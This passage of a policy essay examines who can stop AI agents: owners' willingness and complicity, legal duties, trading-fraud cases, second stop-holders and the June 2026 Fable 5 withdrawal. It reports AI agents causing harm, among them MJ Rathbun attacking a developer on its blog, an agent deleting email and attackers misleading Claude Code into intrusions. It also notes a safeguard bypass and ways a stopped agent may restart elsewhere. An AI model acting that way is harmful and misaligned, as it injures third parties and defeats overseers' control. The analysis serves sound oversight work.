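| Acts as a safety component in a lift | From August 2, 2028 |
| Buys stock for a shop | Never, under the current rules |
| Writes code as its owner's hobby | Never, under the current rules |

Systems already on the market when the listed-purpose rules take effect are exempt unless someone later substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that buys a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without a legal duty to suspend it. Agents change often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but that depends on what counts as a substantial modification.

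An owner may not be able to avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a combination of systems as one system if each influences the decision, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that only collects information about job applicants could then count as part of the high-risk system that ranks them.

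The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of deployers. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably qualify, if the Act applied to that person. Even without the exemption, the operator would have had no duty to suspend the agent if the rules had been in force, because contributing code isn't a high-risk purpose.

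Other countries have done less. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. American state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Congress has not created a general duty to stop an AI system, though a member introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

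### Which well-meaning owners will stop

The premise of will is reasonable when the owner runs an established business and her agent causes large, visible harm. She could lose her reputation, assets and customers, and when the loss is large, stopping the agent is worthwhile even if she expects to pay only a small part of it. Most owners would also feel bad about letting the agent continue.

The owner's power to stop an agent protects third parties much less reliably when the owner is anonymous or owns very little. Liability doesn't reach such an owner, the AI Act's duties mostly don't apply to her, and whether her conscience leads her to stop the agent depends on how much she knows and cares about people she has never met. Cheap agents increase the number of such owners, because a person no longer needs a company, staff or much money to affect thousands of strangers.

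Small harms could also add up. The shopkeeper's 600 questions cause a net loss of 210 dollars an hour, which hardly seems to justify a new law. If 10,000 shopkeepers used the same agent in the same way, the net loss would be 2.1 million dollars an hour, yet each could still believe her own agent was a minor nuisance.

The easiest improvement may be to require each agent to give a working contact address for its owner. A platform could forward the messages so that the owner wouldn't have to make her name public. The requirement would make her more likely to have to answer for the harm, and the people affected could tell her how much the agent is hurting them. Shambaugh could ask the operator to shut down MJ Rathbun only after the operator chose to write to him, but with a contact address he could have asked on the first day.

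## When the owner is complicit

The shopkeeper's agent wasted sellers' time by pestering them, but only as a side effect of getting cheap stock for her. Some owners gain from the harm itself, which gives them a reason to keep the agent running.

Suppose a shopkeeper's agent starts filing false complaints against rival bidders. The marketplace suspends each rival for a few days, and the shopkeeper wins auctions at lower prices. If she is selfish and saves 40 cents for every dollar her rivals lose, she stops the agent only if she expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm (ignoring the agent's fees). This threshold stays the same when the harm is greater, because her savings grow in proportion.

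### Four grades of fault

The law usually treats owners differently according to what they knew and wanted. The names and boundaries vary between countries, but four grades are useful here:

- A **careless** owner doesn't realise that her agent is doing harm, although a reasonable owner would.
- A **wilfully blind** owner believes that it is probably doing harm and deliberately avoids finding out.
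- A **knowing** owner is aware of the harm, or practically certain of it, but it isn't her aim.
- An **intending** owner wants the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

American law also recognises recklessness, which falls between carelessness and knowledge. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway.

Now suppose the false complaints cost one rival 2,000 dollars, and the shopkeeper doesn't stop the agent during its 30-day mandate.

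| Grade | What the shopkeeper did | What might have made her stop |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Never opened the weekly reports that listed the complaints | Reading a report |
| Wilfully blind | Noticed rivals vanishing before her auctions and switched the reports off | Evidence she couldn't avoid |
| Knowing | Read the reports but kept the agent because it was also good at finding bargains | Having to pay for the rivals' losses |
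| Intending | Kept the agent running in order to get rivals suspended | Losing more than the suspensions earned her |

The rival loses 2,000 dollars in every row, and the agent's record of its actions could be identical. The last two owners differ in how they would react if the marketplace began rejecting the complaints. The knowing owner wouldn't mind as long as the bargains continued, whereas the intending owner would want the agent to write more convincing complaints.

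### Navinder Sarao's program

Navinder Sarao traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange from his home in Britain, mainly in futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. He made some of his money by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. His main program placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers, the price tended to fall, and Sarao profited from the movement with smaller, genuine orders.

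He started and stopped the program by clicking a button on his screen. He activated it 3,653 times between April 2010 and April 2015, for an average of about seven minutes each time, according to the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), a settlement with the US futures regulator in which Sarao admitted the findings. Only 90 of the program's 19,888 orders were even partly filled. The program earned him at least 9.7 million dollars, and two other spoofing techniques earned him another 3.2 million.

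Sarao was an owner who intended to spoof. In February 2009 he asked a programmer to make it easy to vary the size of his orders, because otherwise people would notice, "rendering my spoofing pointless".

Sarao's broker had also warned him. *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (LaBerta, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the criminal charges, describes an alert the exchange sent to the broker in March 2010 about a burst of cancelled orders. The broker told Sarao that this was "not allowed". On March 31 Sarao apologised and said he had only been showing a friend, for "5 mins", what high-speed traders did all day. On April 27 he ran the program 60 times, for more than three and a half hours in total.

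On May 6, 2010, the day of the "Flash Crash", he ran the program for almost four and a half hours. American share prices plunged that day and largely recovered within minutes. He switched the program off at 1:40 pm, two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began. The regulator found that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which was one of several causes of the crash. The exchange wrote to him the same day about some of his earlier orders, reminding him that it expected orders to be genuine. He told his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass".

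Sarao kept spoofing until April 2015, five years after his apology. On April 17 the regulator sued him and a US court froze his assets, and four days later British authorities arrested him (CFTC, 2016). In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The settlement required him to give up $12.9 million in profits, pay a $25.7 million penalty and permanently stop trading in these markets.

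### Bots that traded with themselves

Several firms sold a similar deception, wash trading, as a service. In wash trading, the same party buys and sells an asset to make it look more popular than it is. Companies that had created cryptocurrency tokens paid these firms, so-called market makers, to do this with bots, hoping to attract real buyers.

One supplier was MyTrade, whose founder, Liu Zhou, is the defendant in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Liu Zhou* (2024). Clients used a dashboard to set a daily range of fake trading, and the bots supplied it. In a video for business partners, MyTrade promised "natural, real-looking wash trades". The service could cost as little as 500 dollars a month. Referring to the outside buyers, Zhou told a prospective client that "we have to make them lose money in order to make profit". This is intention in the sense defined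 above, because the buyers' losses were the source of the profit.

The prospective client was part of an undercover operation. The investigation began with a tip from the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a token company called Saitama, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto Firms Charged With Market Manipulation in US Sting* (2024). The FBI then created its own token to see who would offer to manipulate it. On October 2, 2024, MyTrade's bots were still making millions of dollars in wash trades for about 60 clients when law enforcement had them switched off. A week later, prosecutors announced charges against 18 people and firms and the seizure of more than $25 million in cryptocurrency (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*).

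Three of the market makers' cases have ended in guilty pleas.

| Firm | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MyTrade | About 2021 to October 2024 | Founder pleaded guilty; firm had to deactivate its wash-trading bots permanently |
| Gotbit | 2018 to 2024 | About 23 million dollars forfeited; founder sentenced to eight months in prison; firm had to cease operating |
| CLS Global | Offered wash trading to undercover investigators in July and August 2024 | 428,059 dollars in fines and seized cryptocurrency; three-year ban from US cryptocurrency markets |

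In the MyTrade case, both the client and the supplier had some control over the bots. Giving a second person the power to stop an agent provides little protection if that person also profits from the agent.

### How the power to stop can help a complicit owner

A spoofer needs a fast and reliable way to cancel, so a better cancel-all command would have made Sarao's scheme safer only for him. He asked for a function that would withdraw an order if the market came close to it, since a large sell order that traded could have cost him a great deal. Switching off the program was also profitable, because the price typically recovered when he did so, and according to LaBerta he usually bought contracts and resold them as it rose.

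A complicit owner can also stop the agent while somebody is watching and start it again later. If the marketplace asks the shopkeeper about the false complaints, she can pause the agent for a week, and anyone who checks will find it idle. The rival can't tell a pause from a permanent stop, and may have to gather new evidence when the complaints resume. Sarao's apology in March 2010 had much the same effect, although it isn't clear whether he stopped spoofing at all before April 27.

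The owner can then blame the machine. Sarao instead denied using one. In July 2010 he told Eurex, a German exchange, that he entered and deleted all his orders by hand, and in 2014 he described himself to the British regulator as "an old school point and click prop trader". Admitting to the program would have hurt him, because he had told programmers what each function should do. The owner of an AI agent may not need to leave such evidence. The shopkeeper could tell hers to get the cheapest stock it can by any means, and leave it to think of the false complaints. If somebody catches the agent, she can stop it at once and appear merely careless.

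That excuse weakens once someone has told her about the complaints. If she could have stopped the agent and didn't, she can't easily argue that it acted against her wishes.

### Letting an unauthorised act stand

In the law of agency, a principal ratifies an agent's unauthorised act when she learns of it and accepts it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, she can do this by approving the act openly or by behaving in a way that reasonably implies approval, such as keeping the benefit once she knows how the agent obtained it. The law then treats the act as if she had authorised it from the beginning.

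Suppose the shopkeeper's mandate covers bidding but not complaints. On day 10 she learns from a report what the agent has been doing, but she keeps the savings and lets it run. She might have argued that the complaints from the first ten days were outside the mandate. By accepting them she probably loses that argument, and the rival can claim for the early suspensions as well as the later ones. Stopping the agent on day 10 might not be enough to avoid this. She would be much safer if she also withdrew the complaints and told the marketplace that they were false.

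A principal generally has to know the important facts before she can ratify an act, so the careless owner in the table ratifies nothing. The rule rewards ignorance less than it may seem to, because a principal can also ratify an act if she knows that her information is incomplete and accepts the act anyway. This exception could cover the wilfully blind owner who switched off the reports.

The effect of silence varies by jurisdiction. In Germany, if the other party to an unauthorised contract asks the principal to approve it and she doesn't answer within two weeks, the law treats her silence as a refusal. Ratification mainly concerns civil liability. Approving a crime after it is over doesn't usually make someone guilty of it, though someone who knowingly lets an agent commit more crimes may be guilty of those.

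### Is criminal law enough?

One reply is that complicit owners are criminals, and the state already has ways to deal with them. The trading cases partly support this, since the authorities stopped Sarao and the market makers and took large sums from them.

But the authorities took a long time to act. Gotbit's founder described his wash-trading code in a 2019 interview, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*, and the firm carried on until 2024. MyTrade announced its tool in July 2022 and ran it for more than two years. Most of the delay came before anyone with the power to intervene was paying enough attention. Once the authorities were looking, they could act quickly. Only six weeks passed between the first undercover call about MyTrade and the end of its bots.

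A long delay also weakens the threat of punishment, because an owner may expect never to face it. Sarao had to pay three times what he had gained from spoofing, including the gains themselves. If that were the only punishment, anyone who thought the chance of getting caught was below one in three would still expect to profit from spoofing. Prison makes the threat stronger, but it's hard to know by how much.

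Prosecutors can reach owners abroad if their country cooperates. CLS Global was registered in the United Arab Emirates and all its staff worked outside the United States, yet it pleaded guilty. Sarao fought extradition for a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The US Attorney, CFTC and Navinder Sarao* (2016), but a US court order had barred him from trading since June 2015, so the fight delayed his punishment without letting him keep trading. Three defendants in the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) reached an American court about six months after their arrest in Singapore. By contrast, prosecutors charged two Gotbit directors from Russia in 2024, and the announcement of the founder's sentence eight months later doesn't mention that either had been arrested.

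These cases are a poor test of whether anonymous owners can be found, because Sarao traded through a broker under an identifying code, and the market makers advertised for customers and took video calls with strangers. An undercover buyer can find a firm that sells manipulation, but not someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran an agent privately and had nothing to sell.

The biggest gap may be in cases where the harm is small. In late August 2024, MyTrade's bots were producing only about $1,000 to $1,500 of fake trading a day for one client. A prosecutor probably wouldn't open a case over that alone. The October charges covered the leaders of four token companies, but MyTrade alone had about 60 clients. The authorities stopped the other clients' fake trading by shutting down the bots they shared. If 60 shopkeepers each ran an agent on their own computer, the authorities might have no single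 system to shut down.

### AI agents with complicit owners

Sarao's program and the wash-trading bots followed fixed instructions. These cases are good evidence of how owners behave, but they can't show how a court would treat an owner whose agent chose the harmful method itself.

People have used an AI agent with harmful intent in at least one well-documented case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few. The attackers chose the targets and told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. It closed the accounts over about ten days. The attackers could presumably have stopped the agent at any time, but they wanted it to break in.

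There is much less evidence about ordinary owners who discover that their agent is harming others and keep it running for profit. MJ Rathbun's operator is perhaps the nearest example from 2025 or 2026, but there was no obvious profit, and the operator's state of mind is still uncertain. Such cases may be rare so far. They may also be hard to recognise, because an owner who says nothing and lets the agent choose its methods looks much like a careless one.

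The premise that the owner is willing to stop the agent can still hold for a careless owner, who may stop it once somebody tells her what is happening. A wilfully blind owner is harder to persuade, although a complaint that she can't ignore may help. A knowing owner will stop only if the consequences for her become serious enough or she can no longer square it with her conscience. The premise is false for an owner who intends the harm, and giving her a faster or more reliable stop doesn't help the people she is harming. In the trading cases, the conduct ended because of interventions that the owners couldn't reverse with a click, such as Sarao's trading ban and the permanent shutdown of MyTrade's bots.

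## Giving someone else a second stop

Courts and regulators stopped Sarao and the wash-trading firms, but only after years. Somebody closer to an agent could act sooner. The shopkeeper's agent depends on the marketplace where it bids, the company that hosts it, the developer of its model and the payment network that carries its purchases, and each of them could cut off part of what it does. Clearing houses are in a similar position on financial exchanges. But if these parties had the authority to halt an agent they don't own, they could also end useful work.

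### The case for the owner alone

The owner knows what the agent is for. A marketplace might mistake 40 bids in an hour for a malfunction when the shopkeeper ordered exactly that before the holidays. Outsiders who stop a system they don't understand can also cause an accident. Perez describes a freight train full of crude oil that its engineer parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. He had set too few hand brakes, so the train also needed its air brakes, which worked only while a locomotive was running. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. On a far smaller scale, someone who cuts off the shopkeeper's agent could leave 40 bids open with nothing managing them.

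The owner also has a right to run lawful software. An agent that compares prices annoys sellers with high prices, and one that checks a company's public claims annoys the company. If the people it annoys can stop it, she needs their permission to do something legal. A marketplace that sells its own shopping agent would have an extra reason to find fault with hers, because the two compete.

Responsibility is clearer when only the shopkeeper can stop the agent. If the marketplace can stop it too, she may watch less closely because she expects the marketplace to step in, while the marketplace assumes that she is watching. The power to stop was similarly shared near Boston, where every rider who passed the man caught in the escalator was allowed to press the button.

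Finally, each extra holder can make mistakes, abuse the power or lose it to an impostor. Broad stops are especially costly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court suspended what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", but the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez.

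Someone who accepts all this would give owners better stop controls and automatic spending limits, and make them pay for the harm their agents do. These measures seem to be enough for an agent that can hurt only its owner.

### Where a second holder would have helped

The argument for a second holder depends on cases in which the owner's stop failed, and on whether anybody else could have done better.

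| Premise that failed | Case | What somebody else did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | OpenClaw kept deleting Yue's email | Her email provider could have cut off its access |
| Notice | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it | Hugging Face removed them from its own servers |
| Control | Thieves used the tokens of Drift's customers | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every customer's Salesforce token |
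| Will | MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh | GitHub could have suspended its account |

The Hugging Face and Drift cases are the best evidence for a second stop, because a second holder acted in both. Yue's case is weak evidence, because her provider would have had little reason to intervene. From outside, an agent clearing out an inbox against its owner's wishes looks much the same as the owner doing it herself.

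Giving someone else the power to stop an agent is most valuable when a thief has the credentials or the owner wants the agent to cause harm. Better software can fix a stop command that doesn't work, and an automatic limit can make up for some inattention, but neither helps in those two cases.

### How securities markets added layers

When trading became automatic, financial regulators had to decide whom to trust with the power to stop it. Clients normally trade directly on an American exchange by using the access of a broker that is a member of the exchange. Some brokers let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without first checking the orders, an arrangement known as "naked access".

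In January 2010 the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* proposed to end this, citing the speed and automation of trading and the growing popularity of such arrangements. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 that November. It requires brokers to have controls that systematically limit the financial risk from orders sent through their access. According to a summary on JD Supra, the controls must work automatically and before the trade, so if a client's program exceeds its credit limit, the broker's software blocks the order before it reaches the exchange.

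The broker must also keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Mondaq describes one limited exception, which lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's staff allow this only if the client is better placed to carry out the checks and isn't trading for its own account, so the SEC doesn't rely on a firm to restrain trades from which that firm would profit.

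The broker is a sensible second holder because it generally has to settle its clients' trades even if the clients can't pay, which gives it a financial reason to use the controls. But the rule adds no second holder when the broker and the trader are the same company, as at Knight Capital.

The EU requires a stop at two levels. Under standards that took effect in January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. The firm needs its own because no single venue can see its orders everywhere. Each trading venue must have a kill function too, for three situations:

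- The firm asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own orders.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicate orders.
- The venue or a regulator has suspended the firm.

The venue's kill function therefore covers both a firm that can't stop its program and one that won't.

Much of this could carry over to agents that spend money. A marketplace could enforce a bidding limit that the agent's owner can't raise during an auction. Harm that can't be expressed as a price or a quantity is much harder to block automatically. A broker's software can detect an order that is too large, but a marketplace's software can't easily verify a complaint about a rival bidder.

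### What stopped harmful AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database is the broadest evidence on who stops AI systems. He took the database as it stood in May 2026 and set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. He resolved disagreements between the models under rules he had fixed in advance, deciding some cases himself.

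Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the system. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Of the 1,213 remaining incidents, 972 had no stop and 241 had one.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
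|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Agencies, courts and platforms account for 133 of the 241 stops, or 55%. A database of reported harm probably misses many successful stops by owners, so this share doesn't show that outsiders are better than owners at stopping AI. Perez also doesn't count owners separately. The 76 private decisions include those of developers, who may not own the system that did the harm.

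The classification is only moderately reliable. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but "no stop" was so common that they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the classification of five.

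Few of the incidents involved anything like a shopping agent. Only 120 involved systems that Perez classed as agents, and 81 of those caused physical harm, often involving vehicles or robots. Somebody stopped 32% of the agents, compared with 18% of the least autonomous systems. Perez warns that his measure of autonomy is among the least reliable in the study.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. A second holder of the power to stop it would have helped in those cases only if it had been readier to act than the first. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built one or nobody had the authority to use it.

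### Six places to stop an agent

Perez proposes several stops instead of a single kill switch, because the parts of an agent usually belong to different companies.

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program carries out instructions it already has |
| Connections to tools and services | Owner | The program tries another tool |
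| The server that runs the agent's program | Owner or cloud company | The program starts again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program finishes actions it has begun |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut destroys records needed to work out what happened |

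Under the proposal, the companies that control these places would have to keep a working stop and use it when someone with authority ordered them to. They would agree on a plan before the agent went into service. A public agency could issue emergency orders to hosting companies and other infrastructure providers, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to name the activity to stop, give reasons and say what must happen before a restart. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still necessary, and anyone affected could ask for a prompt review.

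The duty to cooperate matters because volunteers can leave. Security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down its technology after an incident of a kind the bill defines. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting, which Perez's proposal would require.

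An agency is unlikely to issue an emergency order over the shopkeeper's 600 questions an hour. For small harms, a party that already deals with the agent needs to hold the second stop.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A stop imposed from outside can be broad, as a US government order showed in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

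Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The stop was much broader than the order. If the shopkeeper's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have lost its model on a Friday evening with 40 bids open, though neither she nor the agent had done anything wrong.

Whether the danger justified this is disputed. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this enabled a "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest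 in the result, later tested older and less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

The process was poor even if the government was right about the danger. The letter gave no details of the security concern and became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) thought export law gave the government a plausible basis for some controls, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. He called the order "standardless" and wanted Congress to create a defined process. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

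Access to the models returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department, which had ordered the stop, also decided when to end it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

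If the second holder of a stop can't tell users apart, it can only stop every user's agents at once. To stop individual agents, a model developer needs to have a way of identifying them in place before an emergency.

### Refusing to deal with the agent

Third parties can protect themselves by declining the agent's requests, which requires no authority over the agent. A seller can block the shopkeeper's agent, and the marketplace can close its account. The agent keeps running, and the shopkeeper can use it anywhere else that accepts it. This respects her right to run lawful software, since nobody has to trade with her.

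American law has mostly allowed services to keep automated visitors out, though not always quickly or for the same reason. In 2000 a court ordered Bidder's Edge to keep its crawler off eBay after eBay's own blocks had failed. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's pages, the courts first made LinkedIn lift the block. The dispute ended more than five years after it began, with a permanent order against hiQ that rested on LinkedIn's terms of use and a settlement. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like these.

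Refusal does little for people who are harmed somewhere they have no control. Shambaugh refused MJ Rathbun's code, and the agent attacked him on its own blog. Refusal also works badly when the harm is spread thinly across many people. If an agent questions hundreds of sellers, each seller has to block it separately, whereas the marketplace could limit its messages to all of them.

A refusal by a very large company can amount to a full stop. If a payment network rejects the agent's token, the agent may be unable to buy from any seller who takes cards. Companies with that much reach should have to give reasons and hear appeals, just as if they had formal authority to stop the agent.

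### Asking the owner first, or acting at once

A second holder with authority over the agent itself could be required to ask the owner before stopping it, or be allowed to stop it at any time. The following rules might work for these two arrangements and for refusal.

| | Owner first, others if she fails | Any holder at any time | Refusal to deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | The owner, then a named holder after a deadline | Anyone on an approved list | Each service, for itself |
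| How narrow it is | Only the activity in the complaint | Often broad, because there is little time to check | That service only |
| Who may restart | The owner, once she has dealt with the complaint | The owner, after a short pause or a review | The service, for itself |
| Who pays for a wrongful stop | The holder, if it skipped the notice or had no good reason | The holder, if it had no good reason | Usually the owner, unless a contract promised access |

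Suppose the marketplace receives a complaint about the shopkeeper's agent, and she would deal with it correctly if asked. Waiting for her answer does damage only if the complaint is true. Stopping at once does damage only if it is false. Let *q* be the chance that the complaint is true, *d* the damage done while the marketplace waits, and *f* the cost of a false stop. Acting at once is better when

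*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *f*,

which means that *q* has to exceed *f* / (*d* + *f*). If a false stop would lose her an auction worth 200 dollars, the thresholds are as follows.

| What the complaint alleges | Her response time | Damage while waiting | Stop at once if the chance it is true exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many questions, at a net loss of $210 an hour | 15 minutes | $52.50 | 79% |
| Too many questions, at a net loss of $210 an hour | 12 hours | $2,520 | 7% |
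| Orders it can't pay for, costing sellers $250 a minute | 15 minutes | $3,750 | 5% |

So when the harm is slow and the owner answers quickly, the marketplace should normally ask her before stopping the agent. If she is asleep or the harm is fast, even a doubtful complaint can justify a stop. That invites abuse, since a rival could easily invent a complaint that seems to have a one-in-twenty chance of being true. For fast harms, the marketplace would do better to act, as brokers do, on something it can measure itself, such as unpaid orders.

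Asking the owner first also warns her if she is complicit, and she can then pause the agent until the marketplace stops watching. A sensible rule would have the marketplace warn her once, then stop the agent immediately if the same behaviour returns.

Letting anyone stop an agent at any time is best for physical dangers. Perez would require equipment controlled by an agent to have a manual stop that anybody present can use. On railways, pulling the emergency control without reasonable cause is an offence, which discourages misuse because the person responsible is on the train. An anonymous stranger online has much less to fear, so software needs a short list of identified people who can stop it.

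### Restarting after somebody else's stop

An owner who can restart the agent immediately can override a second holder's stop. But giving that holder sole control over restarts would let it keep a competitor's agent off permanently.

Aviation regulators require evidence before they let a grounded aircraft fly again. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020, once they had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly. The crashes justified that 20-month wait, but a similar one would far outlast the shopkeeper's 30-day mandate.

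For an ordinary agent, a stop could lapse after 24 hours unless the holder renewed it and gave its evidence. If the owner objected, somebody independent would decide. The agent could also return with less authority. For example, if the complaint was that the agent had filed false reports against rivals, the marketplace could let it bid again but not file reports.

### Paying for a wrongful stop

Holders that had to pay for every mistaken stop would probably leave harmful agents running. Suppose a complaint is 95% likely to be true, and a false stop would cost the marketplace 200 dollars in compensation. Stopping the agent then has an expected cost of 10 dollars for the marketplace, while most of the benefit goes to the sellers. But if the marketplace never had to pay, it would have little reason to check complaints properly. A fair compromise is to make it pay only when it had no reasonable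 grounds for the stop or broke the rules on notice.

The owner would then pay for reasonable mistakes, which seems harsh if she did nothing wrong. A fund could cover her losses. If a marketplace wrongly stopped 2% of its 10,000 agents each year, and each stop cost the owner 200 dollars, the losses would come to 40,000 dollars a year, or 4 dollars per agent.

Such a fund would suit small and separate losses, but not the losses from a stop as broad as the one in June 2026. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government that month, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order, which would have restored its access but not, by itself, compensated it for lost business.
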